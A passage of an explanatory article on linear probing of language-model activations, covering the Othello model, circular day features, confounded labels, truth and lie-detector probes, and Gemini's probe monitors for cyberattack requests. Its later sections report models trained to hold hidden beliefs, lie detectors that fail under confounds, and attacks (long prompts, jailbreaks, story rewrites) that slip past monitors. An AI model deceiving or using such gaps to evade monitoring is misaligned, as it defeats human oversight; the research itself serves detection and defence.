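The reading matches zᵢ only if bᵢ·aᵢ is close to 1 and the sum, which is the interference from other concepts, is close to 0.

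A layer can store a concept linearly even when no linear probe can detect it. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores "cat" as (1, 0), "happy" as (1, 1) and "is a question" as (1, 0.5), and every text contains exactly one of the three at full strength. The second activation alone identifies the concept, since it is 0 for cat, 1 for happy and 0.5 for a question. But (1, 0.5) is the midpoint of the other two vectors, so any weighted sum gives questions the average of the readings for cat and happy. No threshold can then separate questions from both of the others, so a linear probe can't detect them. Garg and colleagues prove that, in general, a layer needs more neurons for linear probes to read every concept than for a non-linear decoder to do so, and that the difference grows with the number of concepts active at once.

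A linear probe can also succeed when a layer does not store the concept as a single direction. If one neuron holds z and another holds z², a probe reads z perfectly from the first neuron, although the layer's activation as a whole is not a fixed direction scaled by z. A successful probe is therefore direct evidence that a concept can be read out linearly, but only indirect evidence of how the layer stores it.

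### Probe directions that differ from storage directions

Without the third concept, the two-neuron layer is easy to read. Its activation vector is

h = z_cat(1, 0) + z_happy(1, 1) = (z_cat + z_happy, z_happy)

The probe (1, −1) subtracts the second activation from the first, which gives z_cat. The probe (0, 1) gives z_happy. A text about a happy cat produces activations (2, 1), and both probes return 1. A happy text with no cat produces activations (1, 1), and the probes return 0 and 1. Garg and colleagues use the same pair of concepts as an example.

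Each probe is 45 degrees away from the storage direction of its concept. The "cat" probe works because it is perpendicular to the storage direction for "happy", so the presence of "happy" doesn't change its output. The two storage directions don't have to be perpendicular to each other.

The angle between a concept's storage and probe directions can be much larger than 45 degrees. For example, concept i could be stored as cᵢ + 3p and probed for with cᵢ + 3q, where p, q and the vectors cᵢ (one for each concept) all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Because they are perpendicular, each probe gives exactly 1 for its own concept and 0 for the others. Yet the cosine between a concept's storage and probe directions is only 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees, and the cosine between any two storage directions is 0.9. The version in Garg and colleagues' proof uses vectors that are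 only nearly perpendicular, which lets concepts outnumber neurons. They also show that such large angles require long vectors. If all storage and probe vectors have a length close to 1, the two directions for each concept must nearly coincide.

So a good probe's weights need not match the direction in which the network stores the concept, which matters when researchers use probes for more than detection. Adding the "cat" probe (1, −1) to the activations to steer a model towards cats raises the cat reading by 2 but also lowers the happy reading by 1, whereas adding (1, 0) changes only the cat reading. This fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that the mean difference usually steered their models better than the weights from logistic regression. Comparing probes can also mislead. In the example, the cosine between the two storage directions is 0.71, but the cosine between the two probes is −0.71,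 so a researcher who looked only at the probes would wrongly conclude that the network stores cats and happiness in nearly opposite directions.

### The Othello board

The best-known test of the hypothesis used a model trained on Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and trapped discs flip to the mover's colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move from the names of the squares played so far, without giving it the rules or the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. When the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every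 game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes on each layer to classify every square as black, white or empty. Their linear probes never got below 20% error, whereas an MLP with one hidden layer got below 2%. On the untrained copy, the lowest errors were 26.7% for the linear probe and 25.4% for the MLP, so the MLP's low error on the trained model depended on what that model had learned. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

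Nanda and colleagues used the same trained model but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. A disc was "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives each probe's lowest error across all layers, with Nanda and colleagues' accuracies converted to errors.

| Probe | Labels | Error in 2022 (%) | Error in 2023 (%) |
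|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4 | 25.0 |
| MLP | Black, white, empty | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4 |

With the new labels, the linear probe beat the MLP. It had failed with the old labels because they follow the same pattern as "good" and "not bad" in the film review example, which an MLP can detect but a linear probe can't. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is about to move, or if it is "yours" and white is about to move.

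This account also fits the size of the linear probe's error. Averaged over a game, discs cover about half the board. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would get about a quarter of the squares wrong, which is close to what both groups found. Recognising empty squares is easy, even in an untrained network, because a square outside the starting four is occupied if and only if it appears in the list of moves.

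A probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads, so Nanda and colleagues edited the activations. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square at every layer. They counted how many of the model's top predictions were illegal on the altered board and how many legal moves it had missed. Over 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues' editing method, which adjusts the activations step by step until the MLP probe's output matches the new board, averaged 0.12 errors. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads (the parts of a transformer that copy information between tokens) that attended only to the player's own moves or only to the opponent's, which is what a model would need to keep track of "mine" and "yours".

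A linear probe can therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong label. The Othello model encodes the feature "mine", although people find "black" a more natural concept. Nanda and colleagues call this mistake "projecting our preconceptions". Before concluding that a network stores something non-linearly, it is worth trying labels relative to the speaker, the turn or the position in the text.

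The same flexibility makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because its defenders can always suggest that nobody has found the right label yet. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron that holds the square of the distance between two objects in a model that computes gravity. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and the neuron's activations alone aren't enough to decide between the two. In the Othello case, the editing experiment helps because moving the activations along the new directions changes the model's moves in the right way.

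Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiment to seven language models. They matched the models' features to the board without labelled examples, with accuracies of up to 99%, and found that the models had learned similar features of the board. These results strengthen the case that such models represent the board, but they do not show whether one direction per square is enough.

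### Days of the week on a circle

Some concepts have values that repeat in a cycle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one direction. Any two features can be described together as one two-dimensional feature, so they excluded features that they call reducible. A feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift of the axes, its coordinates split into groups that are statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude could be two independent features, and dog breeds could be many features that never occur together. A circle is not reducible, because its horizontal coordinate restricts the vertical one and both coordinates are nonzero at most points.

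Sparse autoencoders are networks trained without labels to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers applied them to the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, then grouped the directions that pointed in similar ways. They found groups in which the activations for the seven days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order, and the months formed another circle.

To read the day, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear probe with two outputs. If the days are numbered n = 0 to 6, the targets are

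cos(2πn/7) and sin(2πn/7)

Each output is a weighted sum of activations, so two directions are enough to recover all seven days of the week, although converting the two outputs into an angle requires a final non-linear step. Engels and colleagues therefore describe their features as linear in one sense (they lie in a flat plane) and non-linear in another (they don't lie on a line).

In this idealised picture, one direction is enough to detect a single day. A probe pointing at Monday gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and a negative number for every other day, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the rest. One direction can also detect "weekend", because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours. But no single direction in the plane can detect "Monday or Thursday", because the line joining those two days crosses the line joining Tuesday and Saturday. A linear probe for that concept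 would need information from outside the plane.

Activations for each day of the week vary more in ordinary text. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured how far they spread within the circle's plane, using tens of thousands of short web excerpts that each ended in a day of the week. The typical spread was 0.65 times the circle's radius, compared with a distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. Most of the spread came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. Swapping the other six days into each excerpt and subtracting the average of the seven versions reduced the spread to 0.23. A probe confined to the plane would therefore often confuse neighbouring days. A probe on the whole layer might do better if the shift can be estimated from other neurons.

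Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the activations to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the probed plane to its average. In early layers, this pushed the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as replacing the entire layer did. However, Gupta and colleagues cite 2026 work by Feucht and colleagues which found that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using that circle to calculate.

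Researchers also disagree about whether the circle represents time continuously between the days. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that it does. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts with clock times, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. Gupta and colleagues then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activations for the day halfway to its neighbour. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activations the same distance along a time-of-day direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

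This suggests that time of day has its own direction and that the circle consists of seven separate states. Prompts evenly split between two days didn't fill the gaps between these states either, because their activations mostly moved inward from one of the days instead of around the circle. Gupta and colleagues note that days of the week are discrete, so a concept that varies continuously, such as colour, might behave differently. For detecting days, seven separate probes seem to match the model better than a single measurement of a continuous angle.

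### Concepts stored at different magnitudes

A network can store concepts in ways that are much harder for linear probes to read than a circle. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) describe "onion" representations in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep updating a single vector. In an onion representation, the network stores several concepts in the same directions but at different orders of magnitude, so any one direction mixes several concepts.

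The idea works even with one neuron. Suppose the network has to remember two digits, x and y, and stores them as

h = x + y/10

The digits x = 7 and y = 3 become h = 7.3. A non-linear decoder takes the whole-number part to get 7, then subtracts it and multiplies the remainder by 10 to get 3. A linear probe can tell whether x is at least 5 by placing its threshold at 5. No single threshold works for y, because as h rises through 7.3, 7.8, 8.3 and 8.8, y switches between 3 and 8. If all pairs of digits are equally common, the probe's AUC for whether y is at least 5 is only 0.55, because in nine comparisons out of ten the first digit determines which input scores higher.

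More neurons don't help a linear probe read y if both digits use the same direction. Whatever its weights, the probe responds to one step of y a tenth as strongly as to one step of x, so it can't cancel x without also cancelling y. A linear probe can therefore detect only the concept with the largest magnitude, unless the network also stores the others somewhere else.

This small code satisfies h = Az, with storage vectors of 1 for x and 0.1 for y. The representation is linear but not linearly accessible, so a failed probe for y would wrongly suggest that the network had lost the second digit. Csordás and colleagues show that training can produce codes of this type. Their results are weaker evidence about transformers, which can access earlier tokens and so have less need to pack a whole sequence into one vector.

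### The weak and strong forms of the hypothesis

How much these cases matter depends on the form of the hypothesis. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes a weak form, in which networks represent some or many of their features as directions, from a strong form, in which they represent all or nearly all of them that way. The essay argues that the weak form is well supported but the strong form is speculative, because finding many features represented as directions doesn't rule out others represented differently.

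Circular features require only a small change to the strong form. Engels and colleagues propose that activations are sums of many features, each with its own small subspace, which may be a line or a plane. They found few interpretable features that needed a plane, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their search missed them. Onion codes are a bigger problem because several concepts share one subspace.

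The essay's main objection applies to any form of storage. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, it argues that a system can behave as if it knew something without representing it anywhere. AlphaZero, a chess program, may prefer one move to another because a search through many possible continuations rated it higher. The program represents its choice but may not represent the reason anywhere. The essay raises the same possibility for goals and deception in AI models. If a model's deceptive behaviour arose from many small habits, with no variable for deception, a probe might have nothing to detect, however good its labels were.

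The essay also separates the strong form from the assumption that every direction has a meaning people can recognise. A network might use one direction to count the steps of an internal calculation. Such a direction would support the hypothesis, but nobody would think to collect labelled examples for it. The distinction matters less for probing, which starts from a concept someone has already named.

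In a reply to comments, the essay's author gave another reason to doubt the strong form. If it were true, large enough sparse autoencoders should converge on a definite set of features, and the author knew of no evidence that they do, even in small artificial models. Autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights can learn different features, and a broad feature in a small autoencoder often splits into narrower ones in a larger one.

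Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proposed a way to test this doubt in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that activations are a linear combination of features (h = Az), that only a few features are active on any input, and that the storage directions are distinct enough for some decoder, linear or not, to recover the features. They prove that if inputs combine the features in enough different ways, no other set of directions can describe the activations exactly with as few directions in total and as few active at once. A sparse autoencoder too small for the full set should then learn the most common features first and keep them as its size grows.

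The theory leads to three predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested on two models that turn a text into a single vector. First, many features of a small autoencoder should reappear in every larger one. About 70% of the features in an autoencoder with roughly 4,000 reappeared in all five larger autoencoders, the largest of which had about 131,000. Second, autoencoders trained on different collections of text should share features. Between 26% and 59% matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation. Third, a broad feature that splits into narrower ones as the autoencoder grows should return once the autoencoder is large enough to hold them all. Peng and colleagues saw this in some cases in hierarchies such as geography and biological species.

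These results partly address the doubt raised in the essay, since many features are more stable than researchers had thought. They support the weak form better than the strong one. A network that stored most of its common features as directions and the rest in some other way could also produce a 70% match, and the experiments don't show what the unmatched features are. Stability also doesn't establish that the features are linearly accessible, because the theory allows a non-linear decoder.

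## What a high probe score shows

A probe can score well without detecting the concept it was trained to detect. If all the French texts in a dataset are recipes and none of the English ones are, a probe for "is written in French" may detect recipes instead, and it will score equally well on test texts from the same dataset. Even a probe that does detect French may rely on information that the rest of the network doesn't use.

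Researchers use high probe scores to support three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that a probe can predict the labels from the layer's activations, which held-out examples and good baselines are enough to establish. The second is that the probe tracks the intended concept rather than something that correlates with it in the data. Showing this requires new data in which the two are not correlated. The strongest claim is that the network itself uses the information the probe reads. Showing that requires an experiment that changes the activations.

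Shi and colleagues draw finer distinctions, with six levels of claim about a feature.

| Level | What it claims |
|---|---|
| L1, representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better from the layer than a predictor that ignores the layer |
| L2, accessibility | A decoder of a stated type, such as a linear one, recovers the feature's value to within a stated error |
| L3, identification | The feature's storage direction can be recovered from samples of the activations |
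| L4, functional substitution | The network behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activations |
| L5, causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the pathway claimed |
| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | An account based on features predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to |

A linear probe that beats its baselines supports L1, and also L2 if its error is small enough. Claiming that the network uses the feature requires L5. Meeting one level does not necessarily imply meeting those below it. A probe can also read a feature accurately (L2) even if nobody has identified the direction that stores it (L3).

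The six levels don't quite cover whether the probe tracks the intended concept, because they are defined for a feature that is already known. A researcher with a probe has only labels, and several features may fit those labels about equally well.

### Two concepts that usually occur together

Suppose a layer has two neurons. Concept A raises the first neuron's activation by 1, and concept B raises the second neuron's activation by 3. Both activations contain noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each concept is present in half of the inputs, and the two labels agree on 95% of the training examples. A researcher wants a probe for A and hasn't thought about B.

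A probe that reads only the second neuron, with its threshold at 1.5, identifies B correctly 93.3% of the time, since the threshold lies 1.5 standard deviations from the average of each class. It gets A right if it is right about B and the labels agree, or if it is wrong about B and they disagree:

0.95 × 0.933 + 0.05 × 0.067 ≈ 0.89

A probe that reads only the first neuron, with its threshold at 0.5, is right about A only 69% of the time. Training therefore puts more weight on the second neuron. Linear discriminant analysis, for example, gives it 1.89 times the weight of the first. The table shows the accuracy of all three probes on A at different rates of agreement between the two labels.

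| Probe | Labels agree on 95% | Labels agree on 50% | Labels agree on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only B's neuron | 89% | 50% | 11% |
| Reads only A's neuron | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 90% | 54% | 18% |

Overall accuracy on held-out examples from the same source doesn't reveal the problem, because the labels agree on 95% of those too. But A and B disagree on about 50 of every 1,000 test examples, which is enough to tell such probes apart. On these, the probe that reads only B's neuron is right 7% of the time, compared with 69% for the probe that reads only A's.

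The remedy is to collect training data in which the labels are independent. Linear discriminant analysis then gives the second neuron no weight, and its accuracy is 69% on every test set. Someone who looked only at the original test set would think this probe was worse, since accuracy there falls from 90% to 69%. The remedy also requires someone to suspect B beforehand.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

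True statements also tend to be likely pieces of text. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between truth and likelihood in their datasets. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that the largest LLaMA-2 model gave the text. Inserting "not" changed the correlation to −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false.

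*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Levinstein and Herrmann cited by Marks and Tegmark, found that early truth probes trained by Azaria and Mitchell did not generalise to statements containing "not". The probes may therefore have detected something that merely correlated with truth in their training data. For example, they may have detected that two terms are closely associated, as "Beijing" and "China" are in both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China".

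Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others with different topics and sentence structures. Adding negated statements to the training data improved average accuracy, mostly because the probes did better on other negated statements. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") were over 95% accurate on translations of Spanish words in the two larger models. This is impressive transfer between topics, but the probes could still be detecting plausibility instead of truth, because the correlation between truth and likelihood in the translation dataset is 0.95.

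To test plausibility directly, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that made no factual claims and ended in either the most likely or the hundredth most likely token. These probes did well where true statements were also likely, but worse than chance on datasets where likely statements tended to be false, like the probe for B in the right-hand column of the table. Probes trained on true and false statements generalised better, so they concluded that the models represent something about truth beyond the plausibility of the text. All of their statements were simple and uncontroversial, so they could not separate "true" from "commonly believed".

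The result also depended on model size. In a plot of the main variation in the 13-billion-parameter model's activations, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in the same direction, as one would expect from a more general representation of truth.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest why a model would learn such a direction. If true statements tend to appear together in the training text, and so do false ones, then recognising which kind it is reading helps the model predict the next words. They reproduced this in a one-layer transformer, which quickly memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false linearly. On this account, though, the direction is useful because it carries information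 about the surrounding text, so it might behave differently when the context calls for falsehoods.

### Lie detectors under changed prompts

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested probes in that situation. They gave three language models 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, with about 100 yes-or-no questions for each. Every question had a true answer, which the model gave as a helpful assistant, and a false one, which it gave in character. They then measured whether eight linear probes from earlier work ranked the true answers above the false ones, using AUC.

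With this design alone, a probe could score perfectly by recognising the persona's instructions. In a second version, the researchers therefore placed both answers after the persona's instructions, so that only the answers differed. They also built three smaller tests, each of which sets truth against one possible confound:

- In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model expects another wrong one.
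- In the belief test, the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- In the compliance test, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and the correct answer breaks this rule ("(13)") while the wrong one follows it ("[11]").

Three of the eight probes come from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, a 2025 paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. One was trained on factual statements preceded by instructions to be honest or dishonest, and another on role-play in which a character had a reason to tell the truth or to deceive. The table gives the AUC of these two and several other probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

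| Training data | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, no chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Similar statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
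| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of these probes look like good lie detectors if you read only the first column. The scores in the other columns are consistent with what each probe could have learned from its training data. The probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions scores below chance when the instructions no longer differ. The score of the probe trained on pairs of replies to the same prompt hardly changes, because the prompt could not distinguish the two replies in a pair.

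On the compliance test, nearly every earlier probe gave the wrong answer the higher score in most comparisons. Honest answers usually also follow instructions, so a probe can easily track one property instead of the other. The only earlier probe to do well was the third from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which compares the activations for "Yes" and "No" after the single question "Are you being deceptive?". It scored 0.956 on the compliance test but 0.196 on separate prompts and 0.000 on the belief test, where it ranked every pair wrongly.

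The new probe's training data include questions where the model must give the wrong answer to obey its instructions, so truth no longer coincides with compliance or likelihood. Independent labels fixed the probe for concept A in a similar way. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the new probe's perfect scores on the three confound tests are unsurprising, since they designed its training data to remove those confounds. Its score of 0.976 with the shared persona prompt is better evidence, although false answers are also the likely and compliant ones with that prompt. Other confounds probably remain. On the model Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three confound tests but scored only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt.

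These results also depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues label an answer false if it contradicts what the model says as a helpful assistant, even when the model is openly playing a flat-earther. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a user sees the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a role. Someone who doesn't consider open role-play lying might not count every such miss as a failure.

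In these tests, the models said false things because they were prompted to. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, also trained 13 reasoning models to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and checked those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. On prompted lies, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four of the paper's lie detectors improved as the models became more capable. On the models trained to hold hidden beliefs, the two activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse. The fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, still did well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. Part of its advantage came from how the models were selected, since their beliefs had to be visible in that reasoning.

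Another way to look for a confound is to test a probe on kinds of lies absent from its training data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses this design, with separate probes for four language models and three further types of lie for testing. Suitable data are scarce even for this modest check. All three types are available for Llama, two for Mistral and Qwen, and one for Gemma.

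### Probes as monitors for Gemini

A probe used as a monitor must track the right concept in whatever users send, and it must raise few false alarms because attacks are rare. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The Google DeepMind researchers trained their main probes on short prompts and on conversations with several turns. Their tests added long prompts, known jailbreaks (text designed to get past a model's safeguards) and attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories. They also included benign questions about security, such as how a past breach happened, to check that the probes detected harmful requests and not just the topic of security.

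The researchers chose each probe's threshold on separate validation data by minimising a weighted error. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a benign security question. The table compares two linear probes with the attention probe they selected for further experiments and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to classify the same inputs. All figures are percentages.

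| Test inputs | Linear, average | Linear, maximum | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| False alarms: ordinary long prompts | 0.5 | 13.55 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
| False alarms: short security questions | 11.41 | 16.78 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| False alarms: security conversations | 8.20 | 75.41 | 11.48 | 19.67 |
| Missed: short attacks | 13.69 | 11.37 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
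| Missed: attacks over several turns | 63.32 | 5.41 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Missed: long attacks | 99.13 | 1.73 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 70.48 | 2.95 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 47.56 | 14.15 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

The linear probe that averages over all tokens catches most short attacks but almost no long ones. The benign long prompts have a mean length of over 900,000 tokens, and the researchers built the long attacks in a similar way, by surrounding a harmful request with code. In a prompt of that length, a 100-token request makes up about one part in 9,000 of the probe's average.

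The second linear probe has the same kind of weights, trained in the same way, but combines the tokens differently when it is used. At each token it computes a smoothed score by averaging that token's reading with the previous smoothed score, and it reports the highest smoothed score in the prompt. This cuts the share of missed long attacks from 99.13% to 1.73%, but it causes many more false alarms, since a longer text has more points where the score can cross the threshold by accident. The probe flags 75.41% of the benign conversations about security, which makes it unusable as a monitor on its own.

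The selected probe achieves a better balance by taking a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and reporting the highest average. It still misses 42.46% of the attacks rewritten as stories, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers also combined probes with language models, using the language model only when the probe's score was inconclusive. Combining a probe with Flash gave a slightly lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since used probes based on this work in Gemini. A probe used this way can be wrong about some inputs, as long as it usually flags the ones that need a closer look.

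### Whether the network uses what the probe reads

Barez and colleagues describe how probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in network activations, from parts of speech to sentence length. Finding a property in the activations does not show that the network relied on it to do its task.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training networks on tasks for which a property was useless. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one experiment, they kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help. They then trained a small MLP probe on the network's sentence vectors to distinguish past from present tense in new sentences, where chance accuracy was 50%. In one recurrent network the probe reached 82.79%, compared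 with 82.93% when the network had trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

Most of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random word vectors instead, the two figures fell to 63.07% and 63.75%. Both were still well above chance, but probes can also detect some properties in untrained networks, so the remaining accuracy may not reflect anything the networks learned.

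An artificial task gave a similar result. The network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect its presence well above chance. The probe did worse on smaller networks, which suggests that a network with spare capacity keeps information the task doesn't require.

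Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, looked for a more direct test of use. They remove a property from the activations and measure how much worse the network does. To remove what a probe reads along a direction w of length 1, one replaces each activation vector h with

h − (w·h)w

This makes the reading along w zero for every input. A new probe may still find the property in another direction, so the researchers train one and remove its directions too. They repeat this until no linear probe is more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

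They applied this to the last layer of BERT and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Before any removal, BERT was right about 94% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. All columns except the second are percentages.

| Property | Directions removed | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
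|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 11.44 | 76.00 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 13.22 | 89.50 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 31.76 | 92.34 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Type of name | 133 | 86.09 | 93.53 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.25 | 85.12 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.51 | 83.09 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

Removing the directions that encoded the 12 parts of speech lowered the model's word-prediction accuracy by 32 percentage points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than five. This is good evidence that the last step of word prediction depends on something in the part-of-speech directions. Probes also detected where phrases begin and end with over 80% accuracy, yet removing this information left word prediction unchanged or slightly better. Elazar and colleagues found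 no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance to the model. With only six properties, they could have missed a moderate correlation, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to show that a high probe score doesn't imply that the model uses the property.

### How removal and steering can mislead

Removal can cause damage that has little to do with the property. To erase grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 of a layer's 768 directions, and even removing that many at random reduced word-prediction accuracy to 12.31%. They therefore also gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its final step. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy recovered to 97.26%, so the missing labels could account for the damage. For grammatical relations it recovered only to 73.78%, so the procedure had also erased other useful information. Retraining alone raised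 accuracy by three or four points, so small differences on this test are weak evidence.

A model may use a property even if removing it doesn't lower accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the phrase boundaries may have mattered in an earlier layer but not in the last one. The result also depends on the input. In the experiment above, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing the ends of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.19%, compared with 57.27% for random removal. The method also removes only what linear probes can find, so the model could still use a non-linear version of the property.

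Confounded labels cause problems for interventions as well as detection. In the example with concepts A and B, the mean difference between inputs with and without A is (1, 2.7), because B is usually present when A is. Adding this vector to the activations moves the second neuron by 2.7, or 90% of the full effect of B. A network that used B and ignored A would therefore change its behaviour, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that it uses A. Removing that direction is no better, because it leaves 94% of the separation between inputs that differ only in A, but only about a third of the separation between inputs that differ only in B.

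Something similar may have happened in the steering experiments by Marks and Tegmark. They measured how far adding a probe's direction moved a false statement towards being treated as true:

effect = (P_steered − P_false) / (P_true − P_false)

Here P is the average probability the model gives to "TRUE" minus the probability it gives to "FALSE". An effect of 0 means steering did nothing, and 1 means the model treated false statements as it treats true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, steering with the mean difference from the dataset of likely and unlikely text had an effect of 0.70, although a probe trained on that dataset was poor at telling true from false. The best truth direction had an effect of 0.85. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the likelihood direction worked so well because they tested steering on Spanish translations, where the true statements were also the likely ones.

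A direction can detect a concept well but have little effect when used to steer the model. On the same model, logistic regression trained on statements about cities gave a direction with an effect of 0.13, compared with 0.77 for the mean difference, even though the two probes were about equally accurate on the translations. A researcher who tried only logistic regression could have mistaken the weak effect for evidence that the model hardly uses its representation of truth.

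An intervention is more convincing when it produces a specific result that would be hard to get by accident. A switch from "FALSE" to "TRUE" could have many explanations. The edits to the Othello model were a stricter test, because changing one disc had to make particular moves legal and others illegal, and the model's predictions changed to match. The random and label-restoring controls of Elazar and colleagues also strengthen the evidence by ruling out the simplest alternative explanations.

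### What a low score shows

Elazar and colleagues write that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot be using the information. Ravichander and colleagues similarly suggest that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one. Both statements hold only if the probe would have found the information had it been there, and a probe might miss it for several ordinary reasons.

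One is a shortage of labels. Suppose a concept shifts a layer's activations by a distance s along one direction, and each of the d neurons has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A mean-difference probe trained on n examples, half of them positive, has an error in each weight with a variance of 4/n. These errors add about 4d/n to the squared length of the probe direction without helping it separate the classes, so its expected accuracy is roughly

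Φ(s² / (2√(s² + 4d/n)))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. With s = 3 and 4,096 neurons, 200 examples give an accuracy of about 68%, and 20,000 give 92%, close to the limit of 93%. The layer is the same in both cases. A simple check is to train the probe on half of the examples and then on all of them, because a score that is still rising suggests that more labels would help.

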